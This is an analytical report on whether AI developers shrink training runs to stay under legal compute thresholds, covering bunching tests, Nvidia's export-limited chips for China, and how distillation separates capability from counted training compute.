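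The developers with the most to gain from staying under the EU's threshold are mid-sized companies whose planned model would be their first over it, and only narrowly. The largest AI companies have less to gain because they already have models over the threshold and employ people to evaluate and secure them, so one more adds little to their costs. They also tend to plan runs far above the threshold.

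Two features of the EU's rules reduce the gain even for them. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so a smaller run does not guarantee an exemption. And because the EU counts cumulative compute, later training could push a model over, so a cautious developer would leave some room. Cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP raises the reducible error by about 6%, twice as much as stopping just below the threshold would. The 10^26 thresholds in California and New York are part of the legal definition, so staying below them makes an exemption more certain. But a developer that can afford a run of that size probably has the staff to comply.

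### Warnings about the incentive

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, made the best-known version of the argument in a 2024 article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology. She wrote that the EU's threshold rewards developers for optimizing models to fall under it, even if this doesn't make them less dangerous. She objected more broadly that misinformation, bias and other harms occur in models of every size, so a compute threshold divides models in the wrong place. She also expected much smaller models to rival GPT-4 soon, and thought a compute threshold would make more sense for judging the environmental impact of training.

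Wachter's argument about incentives is sound, but the table suggests that it applies strongly to a few developers and hardly at all to the rest. She did not name a developer that had sized a training run to stay under a threshold. She did describe how two European companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, lobbied against the Act's rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Companies that dislike a threshold may prefer to lobby for changing it rather than train a worse model.

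In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) cite Wachter's warning and describe techniques that would make it easier to stay under a threshold. One is model expansion, in which a developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues training, instead of training the large model from the start. They put the saving at 20% to 76% of the compute. A 20% saving would bring a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP down to 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. A 76% saving would bring a run of 5 × 10^25 down to 1.2 × 10^25, still above it. This technique, too, makes avoidance practical mainly for developers whose runs are already close to the threshold.

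Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate the danger with a hypothetical developer, and in 2026 Ansari repeats their list of techniques as things developers can do. AI companies have made similar predictions. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* lists gaming by developers as a possible consequence of compute thresholds. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, warns that adding the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training could lead companies to skip minor safety changes to stay below 10^25. The submission proposed ending this practice and separately asked the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26. Either change would have left fewer models covered, so the warning also served the industry's interests.

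There is no known case of a developer sizing a training run to stay under a legal threshold, whether from an admission, a leaked plan or a regulator's finding. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the practice is legal and developers would have no reason to announce it. The usual way to find such behavior is to look for its effect on the statistics.

### How economists detect bunching

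Japan's fuel-economy rules are a well-measured example. The required fuel economy falls in steps as a vehicle's weight rises, so a slightly heavier car may qualify for an easier target. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for cars that manufacturers had made heavier for this reason.

The method compares the actual distribution of vehicle weights with an estimate of what it would have been without the steps. Researchers count the vehicles in narrow weight bands, fit a smooth curve to the bands away from the steps, and extend the curve across the steps. The bunching is the number of vehicles above the curve just past a step. Ito and Sallee estimated that manufacturers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rules, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which undermines the rules' purpose, and are more dangerous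 to other people on the road. They estimated the social cost of the extra weight at about $1 billion a year.

French labor law produces a similar pattern. Companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, and many more French companies have 49 employees than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a large bulge just below 50 in France but not in the United States, so the bulge is unlikely to come from something about companies of that size in general. The paper also estimated from this pattern that the rules cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. With data of similar quality, researchers could estimate the cost of the EU's duties from the number of training runs that developers shrank to avoid them.

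In a model of the French economy, companies with better managers lose more profit by staying small. Companies in the middle range of productivity stop at 49 employees, while the most productive ones grow past that limit and accept the added costs. AI developers planning training runs of different sizes face much the same choice between staying under a legal threshold and accepting the costs of crossing it.

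Notches do not always cause bunching. Ito and Sallee cite research on the US Clean Air Act, which exempts companies below a certain size in polluted counties. Companies moved to counties with looser rules, but the researchers found no evidence that they had changed size to qualify for the exemption. An AI developer could similarly train the model it wants and release it only outside the EU, because the EU's duties begin when a model goes on the EU market.

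### Too few models, measured too roughly

Applying this test to AI requires accurate compute figures for many models near a threshold. The main public source is the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used this database to project how many models would pass various levels of compute. The projections leave out any effect of regulation on developers' choices, so they do not test for bunching.

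Researchers also have very little data from before the laws, because frontier models had only recently reached 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted that figure. Wachter thought in 2024 that the threshold probably covered only GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 3.1. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above it, using Epoch's list at the end of that year. Releases during the year and different ways of counting may explain part of the gap, but outsiders were also unsure which models had crossed the threshold.

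Training runs from before and after the first legal threshold can't be compared at 10^26 FLOP, because no known model had reached that level when President Biden set the threshold there in October 2023. Epoch identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first to reach it. Training probably began while Biden's order was still in force, since the order was revoked only the month before the release and Epoch uses Grok-3 as an example of a run lasting about 100 days. This suggests that xAI did not wait for the order to end, but it may have expected the revocation, and a single model cannot show whether developers generally stay under thresholds.

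A convincing test would require data on many models. Suppose that, without a law, models trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP would split evenly around 10^25. Suppose also that a legal threshold at 10^25 leads a third of the developers who would have exceeded it to cut their runs to stay below. The share of these models below the threshold would rise from 50% to 67%. A researcher would need about 70 models in this range, all with accurately known compute, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual level of statistical significance. In 2023 Epoch had compute estimates for 44 notable models of all sizes.

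Many of those estimates are also too rough for the purpose. If a developer does not publish a model's parameters and training tokens, an outsider may have to estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the run. In Epoch's historical data, developers achieved between 20% and 60% of their chips' peak speed, and an H100's peak speed roughly doubles if the developer uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. For 10,000 H100s running for 25 days, the estimate could range from 4.3 × 10^24 to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The extremes are unlikely, but even the middle of that range includes values on both sides of the EU's threshold.

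Such errors would hide much of the bunching. If developers trained a group of models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and outside estimates were typically off by a factor of two, about 44% of those models would appear to be above 10^25. The French study faced a milder version of this problem. According to Garicano and colleagues, errors in the employment figures, among other things, turned what should have been a spike at 49 employees into a bulge that began somewhat lower. They could still see the bulge because they had data on all French companies over more than a decade.

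Comparing the number of large models with a forecast doesn't help much either. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 in its median scenario, but about 10 and 80 in its other scenarios. If five developers had stayed below 10^26 because of California's law, the shortfall would be too small to detect given that range. Epoch also found that the distribution of compute varied from year to year, so basing the projection on a different year could change the counts by up to a factor of two.

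### When developers stop publishing compute

Epoch reports that leading developers have tended to publish fewer details of their training in recent years. Of 70 notable new models in 2023, 26 had no compute estimate. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, although the total number has grown over the longer term. Epoch thinks the decline is mostly due to incomplete data coverage, partly because smaller models can take years to collect the citations or users that make them notable.

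Developers may not withhold their compute figures at random, in which case the missing data could bias the test rather than just make it less sensitive. A developer just below a threshold has a reason to publish its figure, because it shows that the duties don't apply. A developer just above the threshold may prefer to deal with the regulator privately. The published data would then show many models just below the threshold and few just above, even if nobody had changed a training run. But a developer that had cut a run to avoid the duties might not disclose its size for fear of attracting attention, which would hide real bunching.

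A researcher could partly check for this by running the same test at levels with no legal significance, such as 3 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A pile-up there would suggest a quirk of the data. But selective disclosure caused by the law would, like bunching, appear only at the legal threshold, and a researcher would need figures for the undisclosed models to tell the two apart.

### Other reasons to train a mid-sized model

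Even an accurately measured cluster of training runs just below 10^25 FLOP could have an explanation other than avoiding regulation. Budgets are the most troublesome alternative, because the thresholds happened to fall near round sums of money. Clark estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $10.4 million, including failures, and that a run of 10^26 would cost $104 million. At those prices, a company with a $10 million budget for chip time could afford about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put it just under the EU's threshold even if it didn't know the threshold existed.

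Data from later years should help show whether training runs cluster near 10^25 FLOP because of round budgets or because developers are avoiding the law. The computation a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years, so by 2026 the same $10 million would buy nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster caused by round budgets should therefore move up, while one caused by the law should stay at 10^25 until the EU changes the threshold.

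Chip shortages also limit the size of runs. On Clark's assumptions about speed and efficiency, a developer needs about 1,450 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. With 1,000, it would reach 6.9 × 10^24. It could train for longer, but competitors might release better models first. American export rules, which have also led companies to design chips around a legal limit, make the shortage worse for Chinese developers. Their models could therefore fall below the EU's threshold because of American law rather than European law. But developers own different numbers of chips, so shortages should produce runs of many sizes rather than a cluster at 9.9 × 10^24.

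The cost of serving users probably influences the size of commercial models more than any of the legal duties do. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model with 100 billion parameters was trained with 10^25 FLOP and generates a trillion tokens a day, serving its users takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP daily. After 50 days, the developer has used as much computation on serving as on training. Halving the number of parameters would halve the daily amount, so a company expecting heavy use has a good reason to build a smaller model even if no legal threshold applies.

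But a smaller model can use just as much training compute. The developer could train a model with 50 billion parameters on twice as much text and again use 10^25 FLOP. Serving costs can explain why a model has few parameters relative to its training text, but not why its total compute stops just short of a legal threshold. If a developer reduced both parameters and text by just enough to stay under the threshold, that choice would be harder to explain without the law.

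### What the AI Office could ask for

Developers' own records could answer the question much better than outside estimates. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler infers from them that the office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. A company that had checked a model near 10^25 FLOP should have a record of the compute figure and how it was calculated.

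The questions reported so far concern other matters. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, as a step before any formal investigation. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* broke the news. According to a summary of Euractiv's reporting in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the safety questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release, and went to selected developers of the most advanced models. Those developers are probably the least likely to be just below the threshold.

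Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the EU's notification system relies on the estimate a company makes before a large run. The system therefore will not reveal runs that were sized to stay under the threshold. A company has to send a notice if it settles on 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but not if it reduces the plan to 9.9 × 10^24 before settling on it.

To tell why a developer chose a run's size, we would need successive versions of the training plan, the performance forecasts for runs of different sizes, and the messages explaining why the plan changed. If a developer had reserved enough chips for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cut the run after advice from its lawyers, the threshold would be the obvious explanation, but not if it cut the run because a data center opened late. The records would also show whether the developer had made up for the lost compute in some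 other way, which can't be determined from the compute total alone.

The AI Office could also collect exact compute totals and run the bunching test itself. According to the industry submission in the German register, developers will have to track training compute anyway, for instance to report energy use. The submission also says that under the draft code of practice then being discussed, developers were expected to disclose the figure to regulators but not to the companies that build on their models. Exact totals would remove the measurement error in Epoch's data and cover models whose developers publish nothing, but there might still be too few models near the threshold for a clear result.

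Developers may not hand over the records without pressure. In March 2026, before the Commission could impose fines, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an official had complained that larger companies were hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act already required. A developer that had lawfully cut a run to stay under the threshold would not admit to an offense by handing over its plans, but it would reveal that it had built the model to fall just short of the systemic-risk rules. The Commission could then designate the model as posing systemic risk.

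## What happened when export rules set performance limits for chips?

Chipmakers have openly designed products to stay below export limits, though nobody has documented a training run sized to fit under a legal threshold. Since October 2022 the United States has used numerical performance limits to restrict sales of AI chips to China. After each of the first three sets of limits, Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, developed products that fell below them. Chip specifications are mostly public, so outsiders can check how close each product comes to the limits.

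### Four ways to measure a chip

The main regulated quantity is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by the number's length in bits puts the formats on one scale. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is 4,992 either way. If the formats give different results, the highest counts. TPP matters most in training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

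Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It helps regulators catch small chips that buyers could combine to match a restricted chip's performance, though it is of little use to a buyer judging what a chip can do.

Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters mainly in training, because developers split a large model across thousands of chips that must keep sharing intermediate results. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory, and it often limits how fast a trained model can generate text.

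The H100, the A100's successor, has a TPP of about 15,800, based on 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Press accounts of its TPP differ by a factor of two. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second, which would mean a TPP of about 31,700, but that speed relies on sparsity, a feature that skips half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the Commerce Department's chip rules, counts only the speed without sparsity.

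### The 2022 rule and the slower links

The 2022 rule required a license only for chips with both an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and a TPP of at least 4,800. (The bureau adopted the name TPP a year later.) The A100 narrowly met both limits, with a bandwidth of 600 GB/s and a TPP of 4,992.

Nvidia therefore had to reduce only one of the two numbers, and it chose interconnect speed. The A800, which replaced the A100 in China, had 400 GB/s links. The H800 also had 400 GB/s, down from the H100's 900 GB/s. Both chips kept the full arithmetic speed of the originals, and Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China with more than three times the rule's TPP threshold.

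Slower links make a large training run less efficient, but engineers can compensate by arranging the model so that distant chips communicate less, or by doing other calculations while data moves between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to IFP, a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, H800s were on the market for nearly seven months before the U.S. government blocked them.

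The Bureau of Industry and Security's revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), says that some chips below the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The bureau thus acknowledged, a year after setting the limits, that companies had designed around them.

### The 2023 rule and the smaller margins

The bureau dropped the interconnect test altogether. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes this as the same parameter around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese products. The new rule relied on TPP and performance density, and treated data-center chips in two tiers:

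- Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more, needed a license, which the bureau would normally refuse for China.
- Chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92, could go to China if the exporter notified the bureau and it raised no objection within 25 days.

Chips that companies did not design or market for data centers, such as gaming chips, were exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Above that, they too could use the notification procedure.

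The bureau released the rule on 17 October 2023. On 9 November, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2, "perfectly straddling the line." The H20 used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, which lowered both TPP and density. In December Nvidia added a gaming card, the RTX 4090D, because the ordinary RTX 4090 exceeded the limit with a TPP of about 5,300.

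| Product | Limit it had to stay under | Product's value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 GB/s of interconnect | 464 GB/s | 23% |
| H800 | 600 GB/s of interconnect | 528 GB/s | 12% |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.9% |
| L2 | TPP of 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090D | TPP of 4,800 | About 4,700 | 2% |
| RTX 6000D | 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 0.1% |

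The TPP values come from 8-bit speeds, without sparsity, of 296, 239, 193 and 588 trillion operations per second. The bandwidth values for the A800 and H800 are higher than the usually cited 400 GB/s because the 2022 rule counted all of a chip's connections except those to memory. This includes the ordinary connection to the server, which adds 64 GB/s on the A800 and 128 GB/s on the H800.

These margins are so small that the statistical tests economists use to detect bunching are unnecessary. The L20 and L2 are especially strong evidence because they stay just under different limits in the same rule. The L20 has a TPP well above 1,600, but its density is just under the limit that applies at that level. The L2 has a density far above 3.2, but its TPP is just under the level at which density begins to matter.

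Nvidia could also have tried to sell the RTX 4090 in China by notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days. Instead, it released a card that was about 11% slower. Even a light procedure can be worth avoiding when the product loses little performance and sales would otherwise depend on an official's decision.

### How the H20 could beat the H100

By TPP, the H20 has only 15% of the H100's performance, but Patel and colleagues reported that it generated text more than 20% faster than the H100, and IFP gives a similar figure. The H20 is faster at this because Nvidia gave it more memory bandwidth (4,000 GB/s, against the H100's 3,350 GB/s), even though it cut the chip's arithmetic performance.

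Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, so that it occupies 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read every parameter from memory and perform about two operations with each:

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 17.5 milliseconds | 20.9 milliseconds |
| Doing the arithmetic | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |

Both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory, so the H100 gains little from finishing its arithmetic almost seven times as fast. Overall, the H20 is 19% faster.

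The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can read each parameter once for all of them, so reading the parameters takes no longer, but the arithmetic grows with each user. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. Long conversations favor the H20 because the chip must also read a separate record of each one. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic takes most of the time and the H100 is much faster.

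TPP was therefore a reasonable proxy for a chip's value in training models but a poor one for its value in running them. That weakness mattered less when the bureau wrote the 2023 rule, because running a model did little to improve it. Over the next two years, developers began using large amounts of inference compute to produce training data, run reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. IFP argued in 2025 that chips like the H20 had become important for building advanced models as well as running them.

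Nvidia deliberately reduced the H20's arithmetic performance to fit the rule, but it did not cause the rise in the value of inference. That rise would have made TPP a worse guide to which chips mattered even if Nvidia had never designed a chip around the limits.

### The memory limit of 2025

IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the controls. In April 2025, shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the H20. The government did this by letter rather than through a published rule. The H20's memory bandwidth was nearly three times the new limit, which the press reported as 1.4 terabytes per second.

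According to press reports, Nvidia's next product for China was the RTX 6000D, which had cheaper memory and a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. It fit the US limit more closely than any other chip in the table but sold poorly. After three months, the US government decided to let the H20 back into China (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). Chinese regulators then banned imports of both chips, ostensibly to promote domestic ones (IFP, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, 2025), so meeting the US limit did not guarantee sales in China.

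### From the H20 to the H200

In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its policy to allow case-by-case review for some much faster chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the new limits as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, falls within these limits and has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

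This time officials seem to have fitted the limits to existing products. The fastest eligible chip, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900. According to the summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the rule also applies only to chips that companies were already selling in the United States when it appeared. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by designing a new chip just under the 21,000 limit, the way companies designed every product in the table to fit earlier limits. The restriction to existing chips will become awkward as those chips age.

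Approvals ran well ahead of deliveries. Records released by a House committee show licenses for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The entries run from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labeled "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July a Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal," and the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

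Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation in China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). In early December, a House committee privately questioned people about H200 and H20 shipments, and its senior Democrat expects more questions in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027*, 2026).

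Another new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, sets a limit for data centers instead of individual chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license for restricted chips if they know a data center will use them to give companies based in China, or in a few other countries, more than 12 million TPP in total. About 760 H200s would reach that limit. H20s don't appear to count toward it, because the rule covers only chips above the earlier performance limits.

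The rule counts data centers that operate as a linked whole together, so an operator cannot avoid it just by dividing its chips among connected buildings. But the law firm Morrison Foerster already advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion rule, including its category for model parameters.

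### A clear test or a loophole?

When Nvidia introduced the A800 in November 2022, it said the chip met the government's "clear test" and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. This was a strong legal argument because the 2022 rule gave exact numbers and allowed Nvidia to sell a chip that was slower on the regulated measure. The rule also covered any chip that customers could program to reach those numbers, so Nvidia could not have sold an A100 with a removable software lock.

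Nvidia also argued that staying in China served American interests. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said that April that conceding the market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Commerce Department adopted a similar argument when it approved the H200.

Critics pointed to the rules' purpose of limiting China's ability to develop advanced AI for military use. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cutoff and it still enabled AI, she would restrict it the next day. But the H20 stayed on sale until April 2025.

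IFP also disputed whether meeting the chip limits was enough. A separate rule forbids exporters from knowingly supplying chips for a Chinese supercomputer, even if the chips meet those limits. In early 2025 Chinese companies ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. IFP calculated that the companies would have to spread the chips across around 500 data centers, each with fewer than about 2,700, for none to count as a supercomputer. It thought they were very unlikely to do so, and suspected that one of the buyers, Tencent, had already broken the rule.

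Nvidia clearly complied with the published limits, and the 2022 limits clearly failed. The 2023 rule worked better than the word "loophole" suggests, because it made training much more expensive in China, though it did little to restrict inference. At the price implied by those orders, about $12,300 per chip, buying enough H20s to match one H100's arithmetic performance would cost about $82,000, while an H100 typically sold for around $30,000.

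But it did not limit how many chips a company could buy. The 1.3 million H20s would have had the combined TPP of about 194,000 H100s. So a limit on each chip can make a large training run more expensive without preventing it.

### What chips can and cannot tell us about training runs

The chip rules show that a company will design a product to stay under a compute limit when it has enough to gain. Nvidia usually could not export a chip over the limit to China, so it had billions of dollars in sales at stake. A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold can still release it, so most developers have much less to gain by staying under the threshold.

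Redesign was also cheap for Nvidia, which could disable part of an existing chip and sell hundreds of thousands of the modified version. A developer that shrinks a training run gets only one model from it and faces the same decision for each new model.

Intent to stay under a limit is easier to establish for chips than for training runs. No customer wanted an A100 with slower links, so the A800 makes little sense without the export rule, and Nvidia publicly explained the chip's purpose. A smaller training run usually has other plausible explanations.

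Regulators could find and measure the chips because one dominant company sold them and buyers needed to know their specifications. Even so, the bureau took a year to revise its first rule and about 17 months after the first reports of the H20 to restrict it. An AI regulator, which may not even learn of a training run just below its threshold, would probably take longer. (The Nvidia record has its own weakness as evidence, since all seven products reflect the strategy of one company. AMD's MI308, also a reduced chip for China, suggests that other companies respond in the same way.)

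Chips are also simpler than models. When limits on arithmetic speed and interconnect were not enough, the bureau could turn to density and then memory bandwidth. All of these appear in a chip's specification or can be calculated from it, and Nvidia could predict fairly well how a chip with given values would perform. An AI developer can control its training compute just as precisely, but a regulator cannot look up the other causes of a model's abilities in a specification and set a limit for each.

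## How far can distillation separate a model's capability from its counted compute?

Distillation is the most direct way to make a model stronger than expected from its own training compute. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher," usually a larger model, so the student benefits from the compute that went into the teacher. In the multiplier model, distillation raises m and, under most rules, adds little to C.

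### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The soup was too salty," and the models have read as far as "too":

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| salty | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| thick | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| anything else | 0.1 | 0.2 |

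In ordinary training, the student has no teacher, and only the word in the text counts as correct. The student gives that word, "salty," a probability of 0.2, so its loss is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. Training lowers the loss by shifting probability to "salty" from every other word, including "hot," which would also be a sensible way to finish the sentence.

Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as the target instead:

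distillation loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × ln of student's probability)

Here that comes to 1.22, and the lowest possible value is 1.17, when the student matches the teacher exactly. Training now raises the probability of "salty" only to 0.3, takes the increase from the unlikely words, and leaves "hot" and "thick" unchanged. Each token of text therefore teaches the student about the whole vocabulary, so the student can learn the same amount from less text.

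In a looser form of distillation, the teacher generates text, such as answers or worked solutions, and the student trains on it in the ordinary way. The student gets only the words in that text, without the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives. But the developer needs only the text, so this works even when the teacher belongs to another company that keeps those probabilities private.

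### One cost in the count and two outside it

A joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind separates three uses of compute in distillation: training the student, running the teacher to produce the targets, and training the teacher. With the usual rule of thumb, the total is roughly:

6 × student parameters × student tokens
+ 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
+ 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

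Running the teacher takes only two operations per parameter for each token because its parameters don't change. Even so, running a teacher three times the size of its student over the student's training text takes as much compute as training the student. According to the article, most policies count only the compute used to train the student.

Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. A student model may need a tenth of the compute that an equally good model would need without a teacher. But if the developer had to train the teacher first, training both may have used more compute than training the equally good model directly.

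### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

In January 2025 Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation and similar techniques could cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to about ten. Much of their evidence comes from models that were small even then. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and DistilBERT is 40% smaller. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite similar savings in reinforcement learning, where a new agent that learned from older ones needed about a tenth as many training steps.

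A smaller model does not always take proportionally less compute to train, because the developer may train it on more text. Pistillo and Villalobos also plot performance directly against training compute for one family of distilled models. The best of these needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings in compute.

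Reported compute savings from distillation can be misleading, as DistilBERT shows. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind report that it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the compute, but DistilBERT's developers started it from half of BERT's trained layers, so it reused part of BERT as well as learning from it. Under the EU's guidelines, a developer that reuses trained parameters this way must count the compute that went into them.

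### A scaling law for students

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, working mostly at Apple, ran a much more systematic test in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. One set of experiments varied the student's size and amount of text for each of six fixed teachers, and another varied the teachers while holding the students fixed. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, so differences in their performance could not come from a different mix of losses.

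They found that the teacher's size and training text affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. A large teacher with little training and a small one with a lot are equally useful if they predict text equally well. The fitted equation is:

student loss = teacher loss + g × (A / student parameters^α + B / student tokens^β)^γ

The part in parentheses is familiar from ordinary scaling laws and shrinks as the student grows or reads more. The factor g describes how hard the teacher is to imitate:

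g = T^(−c₀) × [1 + (T / (d × S))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

T is the teacher's loss and S is the loss the student would have reached in ordinary training. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to the data. As the teacher improves, T falls but g rises. Beyond some point, g rises by more than T falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The equation predicted students' losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

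Busbridge and colleagues then used the equation to compare distillation with ordinary training under different ways of counting compute. If the count excludes the teacher's compute, distillation gives a better student up to a certain amount of student compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up. If the count includes training the teacher, and the developer wants only one student, ordinary training always gives a better result. Distillation therefore makes sense only when the teacher already exists or will have other uses, such as teaching several students or serving customers.

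A legal threshold that counts only the student's training compute leaves out the teacher's, which is the most favorable of these cases for distillation. Distillation can then look efficient even when the developer has used more compute in total than ordinary training would have needed.

These results also mean that distillation has no fixed multiplier. The gain depends on the teacher and shrinks as the student trains on more text, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Busbridge and colleagues note that distillation improved Google's Gemma models and Apple's own, while another team found that it made models worse. In their experiments, Busbridge and colleagues measured prediction error and used far less compute than frontier training, so applying the equation to a frontier model requires a long extrapolation.

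### Llama 4 Maverick and its unreleased teacher

Meta used distillation on a much larger scale for Llama 4, which it announced in April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes two released models, Scout and Maverick, and a much larger one, Behemoth, that was still in training. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later review, lists Behemoth as the teacher of both released models. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, and Behemoth uses 288 billion of nearly 2 trillion. Only these active parameters count in the compute formula.

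Meta published no compute total for these models. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing compute because it reported chip-hours and not FLOP. But the report quotes Meta's figure of about 22 trillion training tokens for Maverick, and Meta said its overall training mixture had more than 30 trillion. That is enough for an estimate:

| Cost | Calculation | FLOP |
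|---|---|---|
| Training Maverick | 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Running Behemoth over Maverick's text | 2 × 288 billion × 22 trillion | Up to 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Training Behemoth | 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 |

Meta's chip records roughly match the first estimate. Training Maverick took 2.38 million hours on H100 chips, which would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the 390 trillion operations per second per chip that Meta reported for Behemoth. A forum discussion of the release, *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, also estimated about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Behemoth.

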